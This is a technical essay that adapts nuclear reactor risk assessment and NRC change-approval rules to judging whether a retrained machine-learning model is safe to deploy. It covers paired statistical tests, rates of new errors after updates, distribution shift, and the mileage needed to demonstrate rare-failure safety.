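Analysts calculate total risk by multiplying the frequency of each sequence by its consequence and adding up the products. A sequence that happens once in 1,000 years and injures two people contributes as much as one that happens once in a million years and injures 2,000. Reactor analysts usually stop earlier, after calculating two frequencies. *Core damage frequency* is the combined frequency of all sequences that damage the reactor's core. *Large early release frequency* is the combined frequency of accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.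 The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these frequencies as stand-ins for the public's risk of dying from cancer and of dying soon after an accident, respectively. Its safety goals limit the risk from reactors to 0.1 percent of the other risks that people face.

### Changes an operator may make alone

An American reactor's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), lets an operator change the plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria.

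Half of the criteria require the operator to get approval for a change that causes more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident evaluated in the report, in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. The operator also needs approval if the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result not evaluated in the report. The remaining criteria cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of calculation. When operators decide that a change meets none of the criteria, they must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

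The NRC added the word "minimal" to the rule in 1999. Until then, an operator needed approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased", which, read strictly, covered any increase. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC explained that this reading had burdened the industry with no clear safety benefit. Some commenters on the draft wanted a numerical definition of "minimal" and suggested the limits in the NRC's guide to risk-informed decisions. The NRC declined because it had written that guide for changes that its own staff review, and because the guide's figures include severe accidents beyond those that a plant's design has to withstand.

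The NRC did set a number for consequences. An increase in the calculated radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit. For some accidents, the dose must also stay within a lower guideline value. In one of the NRC's examples, the calculated dose to control room staff after an accident is 4 rem and the limit is 5. The operator may let the dose rise by 0.1 rem without approval, but a change that raises it to 4.5 rem needs a review, even though that is below the limit.

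The allowance therefore shrinks as a plant approaches its limit. A developer could apply the same rule to a model's error rate. With a limit of 1 percent, a detector at 0.5 percent could worsen to 0.55 percent without review, and one at 0.9 percent could worsen only to 0.91 percent. Many such increases would still add up.

Retrained models would often need approval under rules like these. For example, a detector that has learned a new category can confuse old signs with it, a malfunction whose result nobody has evaluated. The NRC also counts a change as more than minimal if it invalidates a specific commitment to redundancy (duplicate equipment), diversity (equipment that works on different principles) or separation. Retraining a model could invalidate a commitment to diversity by making the model more like its backup.

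The criterion about methods of calculation applies to models too. NRC staff held in 1997 that an operator has to calculate the effect of a change by running one valid method on the plant before and after it, not by comparing the results of two different methods. A developer who replaces version 7 of a model with version 8 and updates the test set at the same time has the same problem, because the difference in scores reflects both changes.

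### Limits on added risk

If a change does need approval, the operator can support the request with PRA. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out how the agency's staff treat the result:

| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Staff consider the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
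| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Staff consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Staff would not normally consider it |

The corresponding limits for large early releases are ten times lower. If there are signs that a plant's total is well above 1 in 10,000, the focus shifts to reducing the risk, even when the increase is very small. These limits are from the third revision, which the NRC's list of guides still showed as the latest in April 2026. A Federal Register (2026) notice announced a separate new guide in June, in which the NRC accepts an alternative to the 10 CFR 50.59 criteria for newer kinds of reactor, whose licences depend more heavily on PRA.

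Suppose the operator in the earlier example wants to test the generators less often, which would double each one's failure rate to 2 percent. If the shared proportion stays at 5 percent, the frequency of the sequence rises from 3.0 to 6.8 in a million per year. The increase of 3.9 in a million falls in the middle row of the table, so the NRC would need to see the total over all sequences, including fires, floods and earthquakes.

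The NRC describes the boundaries between the rows as deliberately blurry, and it does not judge a change by the number alone. The change must also comply with existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins and preserve *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another. The operator must then monitor the effect of the change. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases in risk and still protect the public adequately. It chose the stricter policy because the calculations are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

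The NRC's rules for bundled changes are the closest match to retraining. An operator may submit several related modifications together, including some that raise the risk. The NRC wants a risk figure for each modification, and does not let an operator offset a higher risk from common events with improvements for rare ones. The bundle should also not create significant new accident sequences. Retraining always produces a bundle of corrections and new errors, and the developer can't accept the corrections without the errors. But the developer can break down the results by type of hazard, and reject a version that does better in snow and worse in ordinary rain.

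The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let operators use a PRA under 10 CFR 50.59 to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions. Operators could use only a PRA that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application, and the change would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

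*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the proposed limits on added risk. The added core damage frequency would have to be below 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, half the threshold for a very small increase in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The added frequency of large early releases would have to be below 5 in 100 million per reactor-year. The less frequent generator tests would add almost eight times the allowed core damage frequency.

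The committee, which advises the NRC, supports the proposal. But it notes that the draft guidance covers the numbers in detail and has little on how an operator should judge defence in depth and safety margins. At present, NRC staff check those judgements when they review a request. The committee recommends that staff concentrate on those judgements in early audits of the changes that operators approve themselves.

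Another part of the proposal would let operators change their calculation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved their programme for validating such methods and measuring their uncertainty. This is close to certifying a training pipeline instead of each version of a model. The NRC doubts that one generic programme could cover the range of physics in these methods, so it would approve a separate programme for each method.

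The NRC's chairman said in July that he hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October, the agency completed a different rule, its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, on data from government demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

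### A better detector in a worse system

An event tree for a learned model can be very short. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has 10,000 hazardous encounters a year, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A learned detector looks for pedestrians, and a separate monitor brakes if it spots one that the detector has missed. When both miss, 5 percent of encounters end in harm. The developer retrains the detector and leaves the monitor alone. Again, the numbers are invented:

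| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous encounters a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detector misses | 1%, or 100 | 0.8%, or 80 |
| Monitor misses those too | 10%, or 10 | 20%, or 16 |
| Harm follows | 5%, or 0.5 | 5%, or 0.8 |

The updated detector misses a fifth fewer pedestrians, but the system causes 60 percent more harm. An assessor who updated only the detector's miss rate and kept the monitor's at 10 percent would predict 0.4 harms a year and report an improvement. The monitor's miss rate in the tree is conditional on the detector having failed, so it can change whenever the detector does, even if nobody changes the monitor.

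Part of such a rise can occur without any increase in harm. Suppose version 8 had corrected 20 old misses, all of which the monitor was already catching, and had introduced no new ones. The detector would then miss 80 pedestrians, and the monitor would miss the same 10 as before. The share of the detector's misses that the monitor also misses would rise to 12.5 percent, but harm would stay at 0.5 a year. This could easily happen if the developer collects training images from occasions when the monitor had to brake, because retraining then helps most where the monitor already works.

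But corrections alone cannot raise the number of pedestrians that both systems miss. If both versions faced the same 10,000 encounters, at least 6 of the 16 double misses under version 8 must be new errors. These errors might come from a batch of summer images that made the detector worse in the dark, where the monitor was already weak.

If a detector and its monitor fail for the same reason, that is a common-cause failure. For such failures, the NRC asks whether a change introduces a new shared cause that has no defence, makes an existing shared cause more frequent, links components in a new way, or weakens an existing defence. Training the detector and the monitor on the same images would link them. A monitor that uses radar is less likely to make the same errors as a camera-based detector, though heavy rain could affect both.

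The NRC's lower threshold for added core damage frequency is 1 percent of its ceiling on a plant's total, and its upper threshold is 10 percent. If the fleet were allowed to cause one harm a year in total, the equivalent upper threshold would be 0.1 added harms a year. The update would add 0.3, three times the increase that NRC staff would normally consider.

The developer needs to know how often the monitor misses pedestrians that the detector also misses, but there are few such cases to test on. In a test with 2,000 hazardous encounters, version 8 would miss about 16 pedestrians, and the monitor would miss about three of those. A monitor whose true miss rate was still 10 percent would miss three or more of 16 about 21 percent of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of a problem. Telling a 20 percent miss rate from a 10 percent one with reasonable reliability takes roughly 80 detector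 misses, which would require about 10,000 hazardous encounters, as many as the fleet has in a full year. Staged tests and simulators can produce them faster, provided they reproduce the conditions in which the detector and the monitor both fail.

### PRA for general-purpose AI

Unlike the detector, which has one job and a tree with three branches, a general-purpose AI system has no fixed task, and most of the harms that worry people have never happened. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment try to adapt PRA to such systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Engineers can assess a power grid by mapping its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how it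 makes decisions.

The method starts from the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or using a computer. Assessors go through these systematically and look for hazards that each could create, so that they do not consider only the familiar ones. For each hazard, they trace the causal chain between the system and harm in society in both directions. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. They choose broad bands for these estimates, for instance a factor of ten wide, because there is no failure history from which to calculate exact probabilities. A workbook combines the estimates into a risk report card.

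Bands work better for a first assessment of a new kind of system than for updates. If each band spans a factor of ten, 0.5 and 0.8 harms a year both fall between 0.1 and 1, so a report card would show no difference between versions 7 and 8 of the pedestrian detector. A smaller increase, from 0.9 to 1.1, would cross a boundary and look much more serious. The same problem arose with Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft, whose risk rose by half without leaving its category. To evaluate an update, an assessor has to go back to the separate steps of the chain and check which ones the new version has changed.

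SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A panel of experts, including language models prompted to act as experts, estimates how these quantities would change as an AI system's scores on hacking tests rise. A simulation then turns the uncertain estimates into a range of outcomes. This method suits frequent releases because an assessor can put a new version's test scores into the same risk model.

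The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If they think AI raises each of the four quantities by 20 percent, the expected damage roughly doubles, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is 2.07. If they think it raises each by 50 percent, the damage is about five times as high. Few people could justify choosing one estimate over the other from test scores alone.

### What the calculation leaves out

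The total leaves out any sequence that nobody has listed. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty and considers its size difficult, "if not impossible", to determine. For example, nuclear assessments still can't include the effect of how well a company is run. The tree for the pedestrian detector also leaves out the rear-end collisions that false alarms can cause.

A measured miss rate includes failures that nobody has named, which narrows the gap. If version 8 overlooks people with umbrellas, a test with enough rainy days will include those misses even if nobody thought of umbrellas. The danger comes from conditions the test doesn't cover and branches missing from the tree.

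The hazards of general-purpose systems are harder to identify fully. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike conventional equipment such as a diesel generator, can discover and exploit failure modes that its designers did not foresee. They advise assessors to leave a generous allowance for unknown risks, and accept that no current method can guarantee safety. A systematic search should find more hazards than a list of common ones, but it does not show how many remain.

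The NRC expects defence in depth to protect against failure mechanisms that the PRA leaves out, including unknown ones, and it does not accept PRA results alone as evidence that the layers of protection remain balanced. Where uncertainty is high, or a change affects equipment across the whole plant, it expects the operator to introduce the change in stages and monitor the results. A carmaker can easily follow this advice by sending version 8 to a hundred cars before the rest. The advice is harder to follow for a developer that publishes a language model's parameters, because it can't withdraw them.

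Critics also object that many of the frequencies are guesses. The reply is partly that people who decide without a calculation are guessing too, and that written guesses are easier to challenge. Comparing two versions also removes some of them. In the pedestrian example, the ratio of new harm to old is

(0.8% × 20%) / (1% × 10%) = 1.6,

and it stays at 1.6 whether the fleet has 10,000 hazardous encounters a year or 50,000, and whether 5 percent of double misses cause harm or 15 percent. The NRC makes a similar point, that assessing only the change should raise fewer questions about the model than assessing the total, if the change affects only part of it. The comparison is less helpful when a new version changes every step, as it may for an AI system that becomes better at planning an attack and at carrying it out. And a limit on the number of added harms, as opposed to a ratio, still depends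 on the guesses, because the same update adds 0.3 harms a year for a fleet with 10,000 encounters and 1.5 for one with 50,000.

When two safeguards share the same uncertain failure rate, multiplying their average rates underestimates the chance that both fail. Suppose a developer puts two filters of the same design in front of a language model, and experts think it equally likely that this design misses 1 percent or 19 percent of harmful requests. Assume the filters fail independently at any given rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, both miss 0.01 percent of harmful requests, and if it is 19 percent, both miss 3.61 percent. The average of those is 1.81 percent, almost twice the 1 percent an assessor would get by squaring the average rate of 10 percent. Nuclear analysts correct for this by treating the uncertain rate as one unknown wherever it appears in the tree.

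Of the objections, dependence between safeguards has the clearest answer in principle, but that answer takes the most work in practice. PRA can handle dependence if each branch's probability takes account of the earlier failures, but somebody has to measure those probabilities again for every version. An assessor who has no time to do this can assume that the monitor prevents no harm. Version 7 would then cause up to 5 harms a year and version 8 up to 4. Both are valid upper limits, but they make version 8 look safer when it is actually more dangerous.

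## Testing a retrained version against the one it replaces

To measure how often a new version fails, a developer runs it on cases with known answers and counts the errors. The count depends partly on luck, so the developer also has to work out how high the version's true failure rate could plausibly be, given that count. This is easiest when testing one version on a fresh test set, meaning cases that nobody has used to train the model or to choose between candidates.

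### One version on a fresh test set

Suppose a version makes *k* errors in *n* independent test cases. The 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is the value of *p* that solves

Σ<sub>i = 0…k</sub> [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − i</sup> = 0.05.

The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer errors when the true error rate is *p*. If the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Version 7 of the sign detector misread four of 20,000 photographs, or 0.02 percent, and the upper bound on its true error rate is 0.046 percent.

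With no errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A developer who wants to show an error rate below 1 percent therefore needs about 300 cases without a mistake, and one who wants to show a rate below 0.01 percent needs about 30,000. Each error along the way adds to the bill:

| Limit to show | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
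|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a developer who plans for the minimum will usually fail the test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, the developer needs about 2,000 cases and a rule that allows up to 12 errors.

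The test cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand video frames from one drive show the same few hundred signs over and over, so they count for far fewer than 30,000 tests. The old version's operating record might reduce the number of new cases needed, but only if the developer can justify how much of it to count.

### Two versions on the same cases

After an update, the developer needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which is a narrower question than how high the error rate is. Running both versions on the same cases can answer it with far fewer cases.

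Suppose a lender retrains the model that scores loan applicants. It has 10,000 past loans with known outcomes, which loan officers granted before the lender used either version, and neither version saw them in training. A version is wrong about a loan if it would have refused a borrower who repaid or approved one who defaulted. The invented results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
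|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,080 | 120 |
| **Old version wrong** | 150 | 650 |

The old version makes 800 errors and the new one 770. Only the 270 loans on which they disagree affect the comparison, because the other 9,730 add the same number of errors to both totals. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed this out in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies the same idea to language models modified to run more efficiently.

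Write *g* for the errors that the new version corrects and *h* for the new errors. The change in the error rate and its standard error are

d = (h − g) / n,  SE = √(h + g − (h − g)²/n) / n.

Here *d* is (120 − 150)/10,000, or −0.3 percentage points, and the standard error (SE) is 0.164 points. The 95 percent interval is *d* ± 1.96 × SE, which runs from −0.62 to +0.02 points.

If the lender had tested each version on its own separate sample of 10,000 loans, with the same error rates, the interval would have run from −1.05 to +0.45. To match the paired test's precision, each version would have needed about 54,000 loans. Pairing reduces the sample needed most when the two versions make mostly the same mistakes, which is normal for a retrained model.

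The data do not quite show that the new version is better, because the interval includes zero. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.068, so if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a gap at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the plain or "mid-p" form of the test over the traditional exact form, which is too cautious. The choice matters most when the two versions disagree on few cases. With nine corrections and two new errors, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.065 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so a developer should choose the form before seeing the results.

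### Passing a non-inferiority margin

Suppose the lender only wants to rule out a loss of more than 0.1 points and set that as its non-inferiority margin before the test. The new version passes if the upper end of the interval is below +0.1, and here it is +0.02.

The new version passed partly because it did well on this sample. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed on 2.7 percent of loans, as they do here, a test on 10,000 loans would pass the new version only about 9 percent of the time. The lender would need about 212,000 loans for an 80 percent chance. A tight margin therefore requires a lot of data even for a routine retraining that leaves the error rate about the same, which tempts people to choose a looser one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a margin of five points for sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers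 catch. Under that margin, screening with AI could miss almost five more cancers in every hundred and still pass. Few of the women in a screening programme have cancer, so a margin of one point would have required a much larger study.

The interval is also too narrow if the loans are not independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the paired non-inferiority test to clustered data, where several cases come from the same source. Suppose the 10,000 loans went to 2,500 borrowers with four loans each, and the differences between the versions have a correlation of 0.5 among loans to the same borrower. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.58, the upper end of the interval rises to +0.21, and the new version fails the test.

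The new version passes even though it is wrong about 120 loans, 1.2 percent of the total, that the old one got right. Its corrections on other loans offset these errors in the average but do not help the affected borrowers, and approving a borrower who defaults may cost the lender more than rejecting a good customer. The lender can also limit new errors, for example to 1 percent of loans, which this version would exceed. To choose a sensible limit, the lender has to know how many new errors an ordinary retraining causes.

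### How many new errors retraining causes

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an error that a new model makes and the old one did not. They trained the same type of image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers each run started from. Both models were right on 78.3 percent of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4 percent. If the differences split evenly, replacing one model with the other would correct errors on 5.2 percent of the images and introduce errors on another 5.2 percent, with no change in accuracy.

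Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide the number of new errors by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all the test cases, which gives 1.2 percent for the lender. Sheng and Lu, who studied updates of small open-weight language models, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 1.3 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports new errors as a share of all the new version's errors, which gives 15.6 percent. Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate, which divides the number of new errors by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For the lender, the expected number is 7.7 percent of 9,200, or 708, so the 120 new errors give a relative rate of 17 percent.

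Language models can have much higher rates. In five updates within the same model family, Sheng and Lu found that the new version failed between 2.6 and 55 percent of the questions that the old one had answered correctly, depending on the task and the update. The lowest figure was for school arithmetic problems, nearly all of which the old model had solved. The highest was for harder mathematics, where an updated Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved, even though average accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Some of the lost answers on multiple-choice tests were probably lucky guesses, since accuracy on one of those tests was close to chance.

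The prompt also affects how many correct answers a model loses in an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the judgements that the old model had got right, while another prompt led to much higher losses in nearly every model family. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's correct judgements. A developer who keeps the old version as a fallback should therefore treat a rollback as an update that can introduce new errors.

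### Separating real changes from chance

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Cacioli borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed, and asked four small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions 10 times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0 percent of questions became reliably easier for the model and 10.3 percent reliably harder. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 12.7 percent became harder, but shuffling the version labels produced at least as large a share.

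Cacioli also compared the two Llama models in the usual way, with one answer per question. That comparison missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and 25 percent of the changes it reported were noise.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 questions on science, mathematics and following instructions, asking each question 50 times. They called a question reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They compared each pair of models on each subject, and all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of questions became reliably worse. Xu and Wu had picked tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed,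 so the share is probably lower in everyday use.

They then drew one answer per question at random to simulate an ordinary comparison. Across the nine comparisons, these single answers contained 175 new errors, close to the 202 questions that had become reliably worse, but only 87 questions were on both lists. A single try can therefore give a fair idea of how many answers an update has broken, but a developer who wants to inspect the broken cases needs repeated tries to identify them.

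Some of the losses depended on how strictly Xu and Wu marked the answers. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, which treats deviations from the requested format as errors, but only 0.04 points below under a looser standard that ignores surface formatting. A person reading the answers might notice no difference, while a program that needs the exact format would fail more often with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has to count any output the surrounding system can't handle as an error.

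Repeating a question averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the randomness in its training. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of training randomness by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks with different random seeds. Two runs gave the same answer 98 percent of the time on the most stable classification task and 68 percent on the least stable. On one yes-or-no task, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was less than half a percentage point, yet two runs disagreed on about 5 percent of the answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) had found the same pattern in image classifiers, where runs disagreed even about images that one of them classified correctly, though less often than about misclassified ones.

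New training data adds more variation. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained classifiers on nine chemistry datasets, resampling the training data for each run. Two runs typically differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points, but they disagreed about 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test molecules. The datasets had at most 4,658 molecules, so a lender with a million loans should see a smaller share of its decisions change. Most of the changes would be near the lender's cutoff. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports simulations in which the decisions that changed between retrainings were sharply concentrated around the decision threshold.

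A developer can estimate the share of new errors due to chance by retraining the old version with its original data and settings but a new random seed. If this rerun produces 100 new errors on the lender's 10,000 loans, most of the 120 in the real update probably come from retraining itself, and a limit of 50 would reject almost every update. Results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, allow a rough comparison. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training, the relative rate of new errors was 30 percent. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports 43 percent for an update that added categories. The two experiments tested different sets of categories, but they suggest that chance accounts for much of the new errors.

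For commercial language models this split is unknown, since outsiders can't rerun the training. Errors due to chance still count in a safety case, because the lender will use one particular version and the 120 borrowers will get the wrong decision from it whatever the cause.

### Training methods that reduce new errors

A developer could avoid new errors by keeping the old model, so the aim is to reduce them without giving up the new model's corrections. Yan and colleagues did this with *focal distillation*. Ordinary distillation trains a new model to imitate an old one, including its mistakes. Focal distillation gives more weight to imitating the old model on the training examples that it got right. In the experiment with repeated training on ImageNet, this cut new errors from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of the images, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.3 to 30.5 percent.

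Averaging the outputs of many models worked even better, reducing new errors to 1.7 percent and lowering the overall error rate. But the averaged model had about 16 times as many parameters, too many for most products. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes averaging the parameters of the old and new models instead, which produces a single model no larger than the original.

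*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* deals with updates that add categories. During training, the method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores. The model therefore has to learn to separate the old categories more clearly, and they keep a wider margin after the developer removes the bonus. The model also learns to imitate both its predecessor and a second new model trained normally, which keeps performance on the new categories from dropping. On ImageNet, new errors fell from 9.2 to about 6 percent. The overall error rate fell slightly in one variant and rose by more than a point in the other.

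These methods address different sources of chance. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging models with different random starts but the same training data did not reliably reduce disagreement after the data changed. Averaging five models trained on different resamples of the data cut that disagreement by 40 to 54 percent without loss of accuracy. A lender that retrains on new loans every quarter faces disagreement caused by changing data, so it should average models trained on different resamples.

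Sheng and Lu tried to catch new errors after training by rerouting the riskiest-looking 10 percent of requests to the old model. In their three cases, the better of two warning signals caught between 29 and 40 percent of the new errors. Accuracy clearly improved in only one case, because the old model got some rerouted requests wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse.

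An update that makes fewer new errors is also easier to test. If the lender's new version had made 60 new errors and 90 corrections, the error rate would still have fallen by 0.3 points, but the interval would have run from −0.54 to −0.06. That range is entirely below zero, so the same 10,000 loans would have been enough to show a real improvement.

### What cross-validation can add

A lender with few labelled loans may not want to set aside 10,000 for testing. Cross-validation would let it use every loan for both training and testing. This estimates the pipeline's average error, so it can help the lender choose between two pipelines, for instance with and without a new data source, but it can't replace a test of version 8.

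The usual error bars on cross-validation estimates are also unreliable. Bates and colleagues simulated a small problem, with 90 cases and 1,000 input features, and calculated 90 percent intervals in the standard way. The intervals missed the true error 31 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10 percent of the time. The standard calculation treats the errors in different parts of the data as independent, but they are correlated because each case helps to train the models that are tested on the others. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the extra uncertainty but requires many more training runs.

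Ordinary cross-validation also shuffles the cases, so a model trained on loans from 2026 may be tested on loans from 2023. The lender will use version 8 on future applicants, so testing it on the most recent loans, held out from training, is more realistic.

### When the test set no longer matches the cases

The lender's 10,000 loans date from before it used a model, so its present applicants may be different. Suppose 8,000 of the loans went to people with salaries and 2,000 to self-employed people, and the results divide as follows:

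| | Corrections | New errors | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 130 | 70 | −0.75 points |
| Self-employed | 20 | 50 | +1.5 points |

The overall change is still −0.3 points. But if half of today's applicants are self-employed, the expected change is 0.5 × (−0.75) + 0.5 × 1.5, or +0.375 points, and the update makes the lender's decisions worse on average. The interval for this mix runs from −0.07 to +0.82, so the version no longer passes the 0.1-point margin. The expected change is zero when one-third of applicants are self-employed.

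For this calculation, the lender needs each group's share of current applicants but no new outcomes. *Importance weighting* extends it to many features at once by giving each old loan a weight that reflects how common such applicants are now. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume the relation between features and outcomes hasn't changed. In a recession, applicants with the same income and history default more often, and weighting old loans will not show this. The assumption also fails if the data themselves change, for example if an application form starts asking for monthly instead of annual income. Weighting would treat this as an influx of poor applicants.

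### When the true outcomes are missing

Defaults take months or years to appear, so the lender has to judge version 8 on recent applicants before it knows which of them will default. One approach assumes that only the proportion of defaulters has changed, and that defaulters and repayers each have the same characteristics as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls this kind of change *label shift* and compares ways of estimating the new proportion.

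The simplest method uses the model's known error pattern. Suppose that in the test, version 8 flagged 59 percent of the borrowers who defaulted and 4 percent of those who repaid. With 10 percent of borrowers defaulting, it flags 9.5 percent of them and is wrong about 7.7 percent. If the flagged share then rises to 12.25 percent, the estimated default rate is

(12.25% − 4%) / (59% − 4%) = 15%,

and the error rate should rise to about 9.6 percent. But if the new defaulters are people who would have repaid in better times, they will look like good borrowers. The model will miss most of them, the flagged share will hardly move, and the lender will underestimate the problem.

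Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is right in 90 percent of the cases where its confidence is 90 percent, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its accuracy can be estimated without knowing the outcomes. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses estimates of this kind to run a non-inferiority test on unlabelled cases. However, a model's confidence tends to become less trustworthy when conditions change, which is when people most want the estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) raises this objection to methods that use only the model's outputs, and adds a second, general-purpose model to check against.

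Even good estimates of this kind are coarse. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of the new method's estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to raise an alarm when a radar detector stops working in new surroundings, but not to check the lender's margin of 0.1 percentage points.

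The lender can compare two versions more precisely because it can see where they disagree without knowing which is right. If they disagree about 2.7 percent of recent applicants, their error rates across all recent applicants differ by at most 2.7 percentage points. Where people can supply the right answers, they need to label only the cases on which the versions disagree. A carmaker that runs versions 7 and 8 on 10,000 new photographs can have people label the 270 on which the versions differ, and the paired formula will give the same result as if they had labelled all 10,000.

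A lender can't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If the old version had chosen the 10,000 test loans, its only errors in the test would be approved loans that defaulted, and the test couldn't measure how often the new version correctly approved applicants whom the old one had refused. Loan officers chose the loans without using either model, which avoided this problem, but the officers also refused people, and the test contains no evidence about them.

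## How far the old version's record counts for the new one

The paired test in the last section works for errors that occur in a few percent of cases. It is little help with failures, such as fatal crashes, that are so rare that neither version is likely to produce one during testing. For these, a carmaker's main evidence is the distance that earlier versions have driven, and somebody has to decide how much of that distance counts for the new version.

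### What driving alone can show

In 2013 the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that, by the 3/*n* rule, driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a 20 percent improvement, allowing for some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles.

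Software engineers had met this problem before. For airliners, regulators translate "catastrophic failures should never happen in the life of the type" into a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), and Butler and Finelli, in the same year, pointed out this difficulty. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that a system can be worse than required and still good enough to pass any test that is practical to run.

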